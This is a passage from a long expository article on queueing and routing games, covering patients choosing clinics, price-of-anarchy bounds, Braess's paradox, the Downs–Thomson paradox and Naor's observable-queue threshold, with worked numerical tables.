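At higher arrival rates, a patient would lose by joining if everybody else joined, but would gain if nobody else did, provided that a visit to an empty clinic is worth the time it takes. In equilibrium, each patient therefore joins with a probability that makes patients indifferent between joining and not joining. They are indifferent when the total joining rate is μ − C/R, so each joins with probability (μ − C/R)/λ. There is only one symmetric equilibrium because joining becomes less attractive as others join.

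For a clinic that can treat four patients an hour, with treatment worth $30 and waiting costing $30 an hour, the breakpoint is at λ = 3:

| Potential patients per hour (λ) | Probability of joining | Mean time in the clinic | Gain per patient who joins | Total gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 minutes | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 minutes | $15 | $30 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 40 minutes | $10 | $25 |
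| 3 | 1 | 1 hour | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 hour | $0 | $0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 1 hour | $0 | $0 |

Beyond the breakpoint, extra demand only lowers the probability that each person joins. The queue stays stable even when three times as many people want treatment as the doctor can see, because most of them stay at home.

The clinic then treats three patients an hour and leaves them, as a group, no better off than if it did not exist. The total gain is greatest when patients join at the rate μ − √(Cμ/R), which is two an hour here. Patients join faster than this because each one ignores the delay they cause to others. With a toll of $15, a patient joins only if the expected wait costs $15 or less, which holds the joining rate at two an hour.

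A clinic owner who wanted only to make money would charge the same $15. As Hassin and Haviv explain, an owner facing identical customers can raise the fee until it takes their whole gain, so the most profitable fee is also the one that makes the total gain largest. The most profitable fee falls from $20 when one patient an hour wants treatment to $15 when two or more do, because a more crowded clinic offers worse service. Hilderbrand and Edelson found that when customers value their time differently, the most profitable fee may be above, below or equal to the one that makes the total gain largest.

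Differences between customers also add breakpoints. Hassin and Haviv describe a result by Balachandran and Schaefer for customers of several types, ranked by R/C, the longest wait each type will accept. In equilibrium, at most one type mixes, while all customers of more patient types join and all those of less patient types stay away. Suppose half the patients at the clinic value treatment at $30 and will wait up to an hour, and the other half value it at $15 and will wait up to 30 minutes. Everyone joins until λ = 2, when the wait reaches 30 minutes. The wait then stays at 30 minutes as the $15 patients gradually withdraw, until none of them join at λ = 4. After that it climbs again, reaching an hour at λ = 6, where the $30 patients begin to stay away too.

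### Equal delays at the servers in use

Staying at home is like choosing a server whose delay is always R/C, however many people choose it. If the alternative is a slower clinic, that clinic also fills up, and the wait at both keeps rising as the arrival rate grows.

*Individual versus Social Optimization in the Allocation of Customers to Alternative Servers* (Bell and Stidham, 1983) solved this game for any number of servers whose queues customers can't see. *The Price of Anarchy in an Exponential Multi-Server* (Haviv and Roughgarden, 2006) uses a simpler version in which service times are exponential and every customer must join a server. The servers are numbered from fastest to slowest. Server j has service rate μⱼ and receives customers at rate λⱼ, and the mean time a customer spends there is 1/(μⱼ − λⱼ).

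All the servers in use must have the same mean time, so they must all have the same spare capacity, μⱼ − λⱼ. Suppose customers use the i fastest servers, and write Mᵢ for the sum of those servers' rates. Their total spare capacity is Mᵢ − λ, and each has an equal share of it, so server j receives

λⱼ = μⱼ − (Mᵢ − λ)/i

and every customer spends i/(Mᵢ − λ) in the system on average.

It remains to find i. Customers ignore server m as long as the wait at the faster servers is shorter than 1/μₘ, the time that server m would take with no queue at all. The m − 1 faster servers reach that wait when (Mₘ₋₁ − λ)/(m − 1) = μₘ, so server m comes into use at the breakpoint

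λ = Mₘ₋₁ − (m − 1)μₘ.

The equilibrium split is unique. For any common wait w, each server j with a service rate μⱼ above 1/w must receive customers at rate μⱼ − 1/w, and every other server must receive none. The sum of these rates rises with w, so it equals the total arrival rate at only one value of w.

Suppose three clinics can treat four, two and one patients an hour. Patients start using the middle clinic when the arrival rate λ exceeds 4 − 2 = 2, and the slow one when λ exceeds 6 − 2 × 1 = 4.

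| Arrivals per hour (λ) | Probability of the fast clinic | Probability of the middle clinic | Probability of the slow clinic | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 1½ hours |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 3 hours |
| 6.9 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 30 hours |

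At λ = 3, for example, the fast and middle clinics together have spare capacity for three patients an hour, or 1.5 each. The fast clinic therefore receives 2.5 patients an hour and the middle one 0.5.

Between breakpoints, extra arrivals divide equally among the clinics in use, even though the clinics are unequal. If λ rises from 4 to 5, each clinic receives a third of a patient more per hour. The fast clinic's share falls because it started with more than a third. As λ approaches the total capacity of seven, every clinic's spare capacity approaches zero, and the probabilities of choosing each clinic approach 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the clinics' shares of capacity. These proportions would keep all the clinics equally busy at any arrival rate, but at low rates patients would avoid the slow clinic, since a visit there takes an hour even when it is empty.

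The wait is continuous at a breakpoint but rises more slowly after it. Just below λ = 2, the wait rises at a rate of 15 minutes for each extra patient per hour. Just above, the rate is 7.5 minutes, because two clinics share the increase. Road networks also have breakpoints, although their routes may overlap.

At a given arrival rate, the wait depends only on the number of servers in use and their total speed. At λ = 3, two clinics with rates of 4 and 2 give the same 40-minute wait as two clinics with rates of 3 each. One clinic with a rate of 6 would halve it. Making either clinic in use faster by half a patient an hour would cut the wait from 40 minutes to 34. The same improvement at the slow clinic would not change the wait, because treatment there would take 40 minutes even with no queue, so no patient would gain by going.

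If patients can also stay at home, some start to do so once the common wait reaches R/C. If R/C is an hour and a half, everyone goes to one of the three clinics until λ = 5. If R/C is one hour, patients start staying at home at λ = 4, the rate at which they would otherwise have started using the slow clinic, so nobody ever uses it.

### How far the model extends

The formula 1/(μ − λ) depends on exponential service times if the server takes customers in order of arrival. It holds for any service-time distribution if the server divides its effort equally among everyone present, as a computer may do with its jobs. *Is Price of Anarchy the Right Measure for Load-Balancing Games?* (Doncel, Ayesta and colleagues, 2014) uses this equal-sharing model. Bell and Stidham also allowed other service times, provided their variability relative to the mean is the same at every server. They let an hour of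 waiting count more heavily at some servers than at others, as it might in an unheated waiting room. Travel time is a fixed addition to the wait and needs a different calculation.

The model assumes that customers care only about the average delay. This assumption is harmless when service times are exponential and customers are served in order of arrival, because the time a customer spends at a server then has an exponential distribution that depends only on the server's spare capacity. Servers with the same average delay therefore carry the same risk of a long delay in the model, but real servers may not. *Rational Queueing* (Hassin, 2016) describes experiments by Kumar and Krishnamurthy in which people chose between two providers with similar average service times and congestion but different variability. Participants gave variability at least as much weight as the average. Congestion weakened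 their aversion to unpredictable service, perhaps because the queue made the total time uncertain at either provider. A split of patients that equalizes average waits at two clinics may therefore not be an equilibrium if one clinic is much less predictable.

### When the slower servers should open

A planner who wanted to minimise the average wait would start sending patients to the slower clinics at a lower arrival rate than patients would go on their own. One more patient per hour at a clinic with arrival rate λⱼ adds that patient's own time, 1/(μⱼ − λⱼ), and lengthens the wait for everyone else there by λⱼ/(μⱼ − λⱼ)² in total. The planner should equalise the sum of these, μⱼ/(μⱼ − λⱼ)², across the clinics in use, whereas patients equalise only the first part.

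Consider the fast clinic when λ = 1.17. A patient spends about 21 minutes there and costs the other patients about nine minutes between them. The total is 30 minutes, the same as at the empty middle clinic, where there is nobody else to delay. This is therefore the point at which the planner should open the middle clinic, though patients will not go there of their own accord until λ = 2. The general formula for the planner's breakpoint is

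λ = Mₘ₋₁ − √μₘ × (√μ₁ + … + √μₘ₋₁),

which gives 2.59 for the slow clinic, compared with 4 in equilibrium.

In the optimum, spare capacity is proportional to the square root of a server's speed. At λ = 3, the planner sends 2.19 patients an hour to the fast clinic, 0.72 to the middle one and 0.09 to the slow one. The mean times are 33, 47 and 66 minutes. Without enforcement or a fee, patients would switch from the slower clinics to the fast one. Hassin and Haviv report a result by Masuda and Whang that the optimal split can be maintained by charging a fee at each server equal to the delay cost that a customer there imposes on others. Here the fees would be worth about 40 minutes of waiting at the fast clinic, 26 at the middle one and seven at the slow one. Adding the fee to the mean time gives 73 minutes at each clinic.

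The loss from letting patients choose is modest in this example, and it does not rise steadily with the arrival rate:

| Arrivals per hour (λ) | Clinics used in equilibrium | Clinics used in the optimum | Mean time in equilibrium (minutes) | Mean time in the optimum (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 27.4 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 37.4 | 1.07 |
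| 4 | 2 | 3 | 60 | 52.4 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 90 | 80.9 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 180 | 164.9 | 1.09 |

The ratio peaks at the equilibrium breakpoints, λ = 2 and λ = 4. Just before each breakpoint, patients still use only the faster clinics, although the planner would already be sending some to a slower one. The ratio falls once patients begin to use that clinic. Doncel and colleagues found the same peaks and valleys in calculations for a farm of 800 computer servers with four different speeds. For farms with two speeds, they proved that the ratio is highest exactly where the slower servers come into use.

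Stidham (2014) showed in *The Price of Anarchy for a Network of Queues in Heavy Traffic* that the ratio stays finite as the arrival rate approaches total capacity. For n servers of the kind considered here, the limit is n times the total capacity, divided by the square of the sum of the square roots of their service rates. This is exactly 1 when the servers are equal and greater than 1 otherwise. For the three clinics it is 21/19.5, or about 1.08. Stidham also showed that a similar formula holds for more general arrival and service times.

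### The bound on the price of anarchy

Haviv and Roughgarden proved that, for any combination of servers, the average wait in equilibrium is at most m times the lowest achievable average, where m is the number of servers used in the optimum. For the three clinics, this ratio therefore cannot exceed 3 at any arrival rate.

To prove the bound, let s be the spare capacity of each server used in equilibrium, so every customer's mean time is 1/s. Any unused server must have a rate of at most s, or customers would switch to it. The optimum uses m servers, which include all those used in equilibrium, so their total spare capacity is at most m × s. No single server can have more spare capacity than this total, so every customer's mean time in the optimum is at least 1/(m × s), which is the equilibrium time divided by m.

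Haviv and Roughgarden's own proof is longer, but it also identifies the worst case. They first suppose that the equilibrium and the optimum use the same m servers. In that case the ratio falls as the arrival rate rises, so it is highest at the breakpoint where server m comes into use. Among sets of servers with the same total capacity and the same slowest server, the ratio at that point is highest when one server is fast and the rest are as slow as the slowest. Even then it is at most m.

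If the optimum uses more servers than the equilibrium, Haviv and Roughgarden imagine speeding up the unused ones until customers are just about to choose them. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged and cannot worsen the optimum, so the ratio cannot fall. A tiny increase in arrivals then brings all m servers into use, and the bound for that case applies.

Their example of a ratio close to the bound has one very fast server. In a version with three clinics, the two slow ones can each treat one patient an hour, and the fast one can treat one more patient an hour than arrive in total. Everyone goes to the fast clinic and spends an average of an hour there, which is no longer than treatment at an empty slow clinic. If the planner moves nearly one patient an hour to each slow clinic, the fast clinic's spare capacity rises from one patient an hour to almost three, and the average time spent there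 falls from 60 minutes to little more than 20. The few patients at the slow clinics wait a long time, but they affect the overall average less as arrivals increase. The ratio of the equilibrium average to the optimum is 1.56 with ten arrivals an hour, 2.20 with 100 and 2.67 with 1,000, and it approaches 3 without reaching it.

The bound took more than two decades to emerge. Hassin traces it to a 1985 paper in which Stidham showed that, near full capacity, the equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by a factor as large as the number of servers. In 2004 Friedman gave an example away from full capacity in which this factor grows roughly as the square root of the number of servers. Wu and Starobinski independently found a result similar to Haviv and Roughgarden's. The bound requires the hourly waiting cost to be the same at every server. Altman, Ayesta and Prabhu showed that if this cost differs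 between servers, the factor has no upper limit.

Doncel and colleagues argue that the bound gives too gloomy a picture, because real data centres do not combine one enormously fast server with many slow ones. They derived the worst ratio over all arrival rates when there are just two speeds. If the fast servers are β times as fast as the slow ones, and there are k slow servers for each fast one, their formula simplifies to

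(1 + k)(√β + 1)/(√β + 1 + 2k).

With one server of each kind, the worst ratio is 1.2 when the fast server is four times as fast as the slow one, and 1.69 when it is a hundred times as fast. Both are well below the bound of 2. But Doncel and colleagues overstate their case when they call selfish choice almost always as efficient as central control. With one server nine times as fast as each of three others, their formula gives 1.6, and the system reaches that ratio at only two-thirds of its capacity. A large hospital surrounded by small clinics might be similarly lopsided.

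The loss is smaller when a few dispatchers make the choices, each routing a large share of the jobs to minimise the average time of its own jobs. Unlike a single patient, a dispatcher takes account of the delay its jobs cause one another. In *Price of Anarchy in Non-Cooperative Load Balancing Games*, Ayesta, Brun and Prabhu (2011) proved that with K dispatchers the ratio is at most √K for any number of servers, even if their waiting costs differ. They also proved that, for a given total amount of traffic, the loss is greatest when all dispatchers have equal shares. Doncel and colleagues showed that, for any fixed number of dispatchers and equal waiting costs, the loss disappears as the servers approach full capacity, whereas some of it remains when every customer chooses alone.

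### What the steady-state assumption leaves out

All these results assume a steady state, but a clinic that opens in the morning starts empty. At λ = 5, the equilibrium sends one patient in 15 to the slow clinic, where treatment takes an hour. The first patient of the day would do better at the fast clinic, where treatment takes 15 minutes. Patients who know when the doors opened should all choose the fast clinic at first, and begin to use the others only as its queue builds up. They don't need to see the queue to do this, because they can estimate its length from the time of day.

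How much this matters depends on how quickly a queue settles down. A standard result puts this time at the order of 1/(√μ − √λ)² for a single server. For the fast clinic, this is one hour when the total arrival rate is 1, about six hours when it is 3, 33 hours when it is 5, and nearly six days when it is 6. At that highest rate, a clinic that closes every evening would never come near the three-hour average in the table, and the probabilities calculated from that average would not be an equilibrium for its patients. The formulas are therefore least reliable at high load, where they predict the longest waits.

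They also don't apply when arrivals exceed capacity, even briefly. If nine patients an hour arrive at the three clinics for two hours, the queues grow by at least four patients and later drain. Every patient has a finite wait and still has to choose a clinic, but there is no steady state from which to calculate the choice.

Avrachenkov and Yechiali (2026), in *Equilibrium Joining Strategies for Queues in Two-Phase Random Environment*, return to the choice between joining one queue and staying away, but let conditions switch at random between two phases. Customers may know the phase, the length of the queue, both or neither. For customers who cannot see the queue, the paper gives explicit solutions when the phases alternate very rapidly or very slowly. These extremes are easier to handle because the queue has no time to adjust to a short phase and enough time to settle during a long one. A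 morning rush that lasts about as long as the queue takes to settle falls between these extremes.

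## Travellers choosing routes as traffic grows

Unlike patients at different clinics, drivers on different routes can slow each other down, because routes through a road network often share roads. Drivers may also abandon a route that they all used when traffic was lighter, whereas a clinic stays in use once the arrival rate is high enough for patients to choose it.

### Braess's network at every demand

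In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which an extra road can make every trip longer. Drivers travel from home to work through a northern or a southern junction. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route has its wide road first. A narrow road takes x units of time when the flow of traffic on it is x, while a wide road always takes one unit. The extra road is a shortcut that takes no time and leads from the northern junction to the southern one, so drivers who use it take both narrow roads and neither wide one.

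Let the demand d be the number of drivers who set out per unit of time. If all of them take the shortcut, a trip takes 2d. A driver who switched to the northern or southern route would use one narrow road and one wide one, which would take d + 1, so nobody gains by switching as long as d is below 1.

Above d = 1, some drivers use the wide roads. The three routes take equally long only if a narrow road takes one unit, like a wide one, so the flow on each narrow road stays at 1 and every trip takes two units. If s drivers take the shortcut and r take each of the other routes, then s + r = 1 and s + 2r = d, so r = d − 1 and s = 2 − d. The flow on the shortcut therefore falls as demand rises. This happens because a driver on the shortcut uses both narrow roads, while other drivers use only one. For each additional driver, one must leave the shortcut to make room, and the northern and southern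 routes gain one driver each.

From d = 2 onward, the shortcut is empty, half the drivers take each of the other routes, and a trip takes 1 + d/2. Without the shortcut, a trip would take 1 + d/2 at any demand. The shortcut therefore makes everyone worse off from d = 2/3, where 2d begins to exceed 1 + d/2, until d = 2.

| Demand (d) | Flow on the shortcut | Trip time | Trip time without the shortcut | Lowest possible mean time | Price of anarchy |
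|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

The last two columns come from a scaling rule. Suppose a road takes time ax + b to cross when its flow is x. One more driver takes ax + b to cross and adds ax to the other drivers' total time. The sum, 2ax + b, is the time the road would take if its flow were twice as large. A planner who minimises total time therefore divides traffic in the same proportions as selfish drivers would at double the demand. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, proved that in any network of such roads, the best flows at demand d are half the equilibrium flows at demand 2d.

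In Braess's network, the planner starts moving drivers off the shortcut at d = 1/2 and has emptied it by d = 1. Between d = 1/2 and d = 2/3, too many drivers take the shortcut, but it still shortens trips. The price of anarchy is 4d²/(4d − 1) for d between 1/2 and 1, 4/(2 + d) for d between 1 and 2, and 1 for all other demands. It peaks at 4/3 when d = 1, where all the drivers take the shortcut but the planner would leave it empty. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that no network with linear-plus-constant delays has a higher price of anarchy.

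### Breakpoints in larger networks

Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini studied how equilibrium changes with demand in networks where everyone has the same origin and destination. They define a breakpoint as a demand at which the set of shortest routes changes, rather than the set of used routes, because drivers sometimes leave a shortest route empty.

When the delay on each road is a constant plus a term proportional to its flow, the equilibrium flows are piecewise linear in demand. If the same routes are fastest at two levels of demand, averaging the two equilibrium flows gives a flow for the demand halfway between them. The delay on each road is also the average of its two earlier values, so the same routes are still fastest and the averaged flow is an equilibrium. The same argument works for any weighted average, so flows and trip times change linearly between the two levels.

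It also follows that a given set of shortest routes applies over a single interval of demand. A network has finitely many sets of routes, and none recurs after it is replaced, so there are finitely many breakpoints.

However, a single route can come back into use as part of a different set of routes. Suppose a complete Braess network replaces the shortcut in a larger network of the same shape, whose wide roads take seven units each. Cominetti and colleagues calculated how use of the route along all four narrow roads and the inner shortcut changes with d. Everyone uses it up to d = 1, and nobody does from d = 2. At d = 4, drivers begin to use the outer wide roads, and traffic through the inner network starts to shrink. The inner network then goes through its earlier stages in reverse. The route comes back into use at d = 8 and empties for good at d = 14.

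Each further layer of nesting adds two routes and more than doubles the number of breakpoints, from two with three routes to six with five and 14 with seven. The number grows in proportion to 2^(n/2) for n routes. Cominetti and colleagues do not know whether other networks have more.

Networks without such shortcuts are simpler. If a network can be built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, it has an equilibrium in which no road loses traffic as demand grows. The number of breakpoints is then at most the number of routes or the number of roads, whichever is smaller.

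### Where the price of anarchy peaks

Between breakpoints, the trip time follows a straight line, α + βd, so the drivers' total time is αd + βd². The lowest possible total is also quadratic in d, with a constant term that is zero or negative. Cominetti and colleagues showed that the ratio of these two totals, the price of anarchy, may fall and then rise, but cannot rise and then fall. Any peak must therefore be at a breakpoint.

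In Braess's network the breakpoints are d = 1 and d = 2, and the ratio peaks only at the first. In the nested network the ratio peaks at 1.14 when d = 1 and at 1.26 when d = 4, and the equilibrium is efficient at d = 2. The ratio has no kink at the demand where the planner changes routes, and that change alone never produces a peak.

These results depend on linear-plus-constant delays. Suppose two parallel roads take x₁ and 1 + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are their flows. The only breakpoint is at demand d = 1. At d = 3, both the selfish drivers and the planner put two units of traffic on the first road and one on the second, so the ratio is 1. The ratio then rises again and peaks at a demand where no route opens or closes. Cominetti and colleagues also replaced the wide roads in Braess's network with roads whose delay stays flat, climbs steeply and flattens again. As demand grows, drivers then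 abandon the shortcut and later return to it, so the same set of routes recurs. With enough such steps, the number of breakpoints can be infinite.

Even a sudden change of routes may be hard to notice on the road. Englert, Franke and Olbrich found networks in which a tiny increase in demand moves all the traffic to completely different routes but changes the flow on each road by no more than the increase itself.

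### Light and heavy traffic

Colini-Baldeschi and co-authors proved that, for many kinds of delay function, including all polynomials, the price of anarchy approaches 1 as demand approaches either zero or infinity. The reason is easiest to see when each road's delay is a constant plus a positive multiple of its traffic. In light traffic, selfish drivers and the planner both choose the routes that are quickest when empty. In heavy traffic, the constant hardly matters, so the delay that drivers cause others is almost equal to their own. A division of traffic that equalises drivers' own delays across routes therefore nearly equalises the delays they cause others.

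The unequal clinics behave differently because their delays become infinite at a finite arrival rate. Their price of anarchy approaches 1.08 near full capacity.

Calculations for real cities fit the theorem. Cominetti and colleagues cite work by Youn, Gastner and Jeong on Boston, London and New York, where the ratio starts at 1 in light traffic, oscillates at intermediate demand and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. A study of students commuting in Singapore found a ratio far below the theoretical worst case.

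### Several origins and destinations

Total travel time should rise less steeply once drivers start using an additional route. This happens in Braess's network at d = 1, where each extra unit of demand adds four units of total time just before the change and two just after. When drivers stop using the shortcut at d = 2, the added time per unit of demand rises from two to three. O'Hare, Connors and Watling saw the same pattern in simulations and conjectured in 2016 that it holds generally, both for total time and for the price of anarchy.

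The conjecture is true if demand grows in the same proportion between every origin and destination. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games*, proved it for linear-plus-constant delays. For other delays that rise with traffic, they proved a weaker version in which the slope may also stay the same. Their proof requires every road to slow down at least slightly with the first cars. This excludes traffic engineers' standard formula, in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, so its slope is zero on an empty road.

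An additional route can make matters worse if demand grows unevenly. The 2023 paper uses an example from Fisk with three towns, A, B and C. On the roads from A to B and from B to C, the travel time equals the flow on that road. On the direct road from A to C, it is 90 plus the flow. One unit of traffic goes from A to B, 100 units go from B to C, and t units go from A to C, either directly or through B.

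Everyone bound from A to C drives directly until t = 11, when both routes take 101. Beyond that point, a third of any additional A–C drivers go through B. They benefit from the new route but delay the 100 units of traffic already on the road from B to C. Each additional unit of A–C traffic then adds 142 to total travel time, up from 112 just before t = 11.

Total travel time can fall when demand rises. At t = 20, three units of A–C traffic go through B, and the total time is 12,444. Adding a second unit of traffic from A to B slows that road, so one-third of a unit of A–C traffic moves back to the direct road. The trip from B to C then becomes faster for 100 units of traffic, and the total falls to about 12,423.

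When there are several demands, *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) treats them as the coordinates of a point, with three coordinates in the three-town example. The breakpoints, which are single numbers when there is only one demand, then form surfaces that divide the space into cells. The price of anarchy can have kinks only on these surfaces, which have no volume, so a randomly chosen point almost never lies on one. With linear-plus-constant delays, there are finitely many surfaces, all flat.

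Wang and colleagues also extended the rule about peaks. With linear-plus-constant delays, the price of anarchy over a cell always reaches its maximum on the cell's boundary. In one cell of the three-town example, the maximum is 6/5, reached when 30 units travel from A to B, 15 from A to C and 30 from B to C. In equilibrium, all 15 units from A to C go through B, while a planner would send them all directly.

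They tested the theory on the Sioux Falls network, a standard benchmark with 24 junctions, 76 one-way roads and 528 pairs of origins and destinations. With linear-plus-constant delays, they found 247 breakpoints as all the demands grew in proportion. Whenever the planner's routes changed at some demand, the drivers' routes changed at exactly twice that demand. In the one cell they plotted, the price of anarchy peaked at 1.003, an efficiency loss of 0.3%.

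They then used the engineers' fourth-power formula and increased traffic between just one pair of junctions. Drivers travelling between those junctions kept to the same direct road throughout, but the price of anarchy still had two kinks. One appeared when drivers between another pair of junctions abandoned a route, and the other when drivers between a third pair began using an additional one.

### A road and a bus that leaves when full

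More traffic never makes a road faster in these networks, but public transport may improve as more people use it. When it does, widening a road can lengthen everyone's trip by drawing passengers away from public transport, as Anthony Downs observed in 1962 and J. M. Thomson in 1977. Afimeimounga, Solomon and Ziedins studied this effect with a queueing model in *The Downs-Thomson paradox*.

Travellers who can choose arrive at rate λ, and a fraction p of them drive. The road is a single-server queue with service rate μ₁, so driving takes

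1/(μ₁ − λp)

on average. Other travellers arrive at rate λ₂ and always take the bus. Like the shuttle described earlier, the bus leaves as soon as it has N passengers, and another is always ready to take its place. By the same reasoning as for the shuttle, a newcomer waits for (N − 1)/2 more passengers on average. Passengers arrive at rate λ₂ + λ(1 − p), and the ride takes 1/μ₂. The whole trip by bus therefore takes

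1/μ₂ + (N − 1)/(2[λ₂ + λ(1 − p)]).

The driving time and the bus time both rise with p, because each driver slows the road and makes the bus fill more slowly. A mixed equilibrium is a point where the two curves cross. It is stable if driving takes longer than the bus when slightly more people drive, and less time when slightly fewer do.

The number of equilibria depends on whether the total arrival rate, λ + λ₂, is above or below the road's service rate μ₁. If the arrival rate is above μ₁, setting the driving and bus times equal gives a quadratic equation with exactly one positive solution for the road's spare capacity. Driving is slower than the bus when spare capacity is below this value and faster when it is above, so there is only one equilibrium, and it is stable. Depending on the other rates, the travellers with a choice may all drive, all take the bus or split between the two.

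If the total arrival rate is at most μ₁, passengers arrive at the bus stop at a rate no higher than the road's spare capacity. If the bus has three or more seats, the wait alone then takes at least as long as the whole trip by car, so everyone with a choice drives. A two-seat vehicle halves the wait, and up to three equilibria are then possible.

Suppose the bus has three seats and takes one unit of time, the road's service rate is also 1, and λ₂ is 0.1. As more travellers arrive, the equilibrium changes as follows:

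| Arrivals with a choice (λ) | Share who drive | Flow on the road | Their trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.909 | 100% | 0.909 | 11 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.17 | 1.2 |

Travellers begin to take the bus at the breakpoint λ = 10/11, about 0.909. Above that rate, more demand makes every trip quicker. The bus fills faster, which shortens the bus trip and draws drivers off the road, so the road speeds up too. The number of drivers falls, as it did on Braess's shortcut, but there the trip time stayed constant.

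The Downs–Thomson paradox appears if the arrival rate stays fixed and the road improves. Ziedins, in *Self-optimising state-dependent routing in parallel queues*, plots an example with the same bus and λ = 1. Solving for the crossing points gives:

| Service rate of the road (μ₁) | Share who drive | Their trip time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 63% | 3.1 |
| 1.05 | 85% | 5 |
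| 1.5 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 |

The trip time peaks at 11, when the road's service rate is about 1.09 and the last traveller with a choice has left the bus. Any road with a service rate between 0.52 and 1.52 leaves travellers worse off than no road. Raising the service rate above 1.09 helps only those who can drive. Everyone else still needs 11 units, because nobody else comes to fill the bus. By contrast, when the road's service rate is 0.8, shortening the bus ride from 1 unit to 0.8 cuts the trip time from 2.4 to 2.1 for both drivers and passengers.

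Two-seat vehicles can produce several equilibria. Suppose μ₁ = 2.5, μ₂ = 6 and λ₂ = 0.5. When λ is below about 1.49, the only equilibrium is for everyone with a choice to drive. At λ = 1.5 there are three:

| Share who drive | Trip time | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.5 | Yes |
| 67% | 0.67 | No |
| 100% | 1 | Yes |

Above λ = 1.64, everyone with a choice takes the bus. If λ rises slowly from a low level, people keep driving until it reaches 1.64, when their trip takes 1.17 units. They then all switch to the bus, and the trip takes 0.4 units. If λ falls again, some return to the road, but the rest stay on the bus until λ drops below 1.49. Between 1.49 and 1.64, the arrival rate alone does not determine how people travel.

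When both options are buses that leave when full, every mixed equilibrium is unstable. Chen, Holmes and Ziedins (2011), in *Monotonicity properties of user equilibrium policies for parallel batch systems*, give an example with five-seat buses in which three travellers per unit of time can choose between them. The first bus also has three dedicated passengers per unit of time and the second has one. The buses' service rates are 1.5 and 2. It is an equilibrium for everyone with a choice to take the first bus, and another for them all to take the second. In the unstable equilibrium between these, one in three of them takes the first bus. If fewer than 1.4 travellers per unit of time had a choice, they would all take the first bus, because too few people would be available to fill the second. Higher demand adds equilibria in this example, whereas it eventually left only one in the example with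 the two-seat vehicle and the road.

Travellers in all these cases know only the average delays. Afimeimounga reports in *The User Optimal Policy for a Simple Markov Transportation Network* that there is always exactly one equilibrium if travellers can see how many people are on the road and at the bus stop before choosing. Improving the road can still lengthen the average trip, but the sharp peak disappears. Chen and colleagues found that information usually helps with two buses as well. But for some service rates, travellers who know only the averages and all take the second bus have shorter trips than travellers who can see both queues.

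## Customers who check queues before joining one

In Naor's 1969 model, patients at the single clinic described earlier see the queue before deciding whether to join or go home. The doctor treats them in order of arrival.

### Naor's threshold

A patient who finds i people at the clinic must wait for i + 1 treatments, including the patient's own, and each takes 1/μ on average. Joining is worthwhile if the cost of that time, C(i + 1)/μ, is no more than R, the value of treatment. Patients therefore join until the number of people in the clinic reaches

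nₑ = Rμ/C, rounded down,

and then go home until somebody leaves.

The arrival rate does not appear in this formula. Later arrivals stand behind the patient and cause no delay. The strategies of earlier arrivals don't matter either, because the patient can count the people ahead. Those strategies would matter if people might leave the queue before being served, but Hassin and Haviv point out that nobody who joined below the threshold gains by leaving later.

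Suppose the doctor treats four patients an hour, an hour of waiting costs $30 and treatment is worth $35. We raised the value from $30 because at that value a patient who found three people there would be indifferent. The formula now gives 4.67, which rounds down to a threshold of four. A patient who finds three people expects to spend an hour there, at a cost of $30, and joins. A patient who finds four expects to spend an hour and a quarter, at a cost of $37.50, and goes home. The threshold is the same whether one patient an hour arrives or 20.

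The best threshold for patients as a group depends on the arrival rate, because each patient who joins delays those who come later. Hassin and Haviv derive this threshold by supposing that each new patient goes straight to the front, interrupting any treatment in progress, and that people may leave whenever they like. The last person in line then delays nobody, so whatever is best for that person is also best for the group.

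Let ρ = λ/μ, and suppose people leave when newcomers push them back to place n + 1. A patient in place n completes treatment before that happens with probability 1/(1 + ρ + … + ρⁿ). The expected time until the patient leaves, treated or not, is this probability multiplied by [n + (n − 1)ρ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹]/μ. The probability cancels when we compare benefit with cost, so staying is worthwhile if

Rμ/C ≥ n + (n − 1)ρ + (n − 2)ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹.

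The largest n that satisfies this is the group's best threshold. It is also the best threshold when the clinic serves patients in order of arrival, because the order of service does not affect how many people are in the clinic.

When hardly anyone arrives, the right-hand side is n, and the two thresholds agree. As the arrival rate rises, the right-hand side rises and the group's threshold falls. At the $35 clinic, the group's threshold is four up to λ = 0.78, three up to λ = 2.53, two up to λ = 10.7 and one above that.

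At λ = 3, patients who follow their own threshold of four gain a total of about $51 an hour. A threshold of two would raise this to $55, and an entry fee of $15, for example, would lead patients to adopt it. If patients could not see the queue, they would all join and the total gain would be only $15 an hour. In this example, letting patients see the queue increases the total gain much more than correcting their threshold does.

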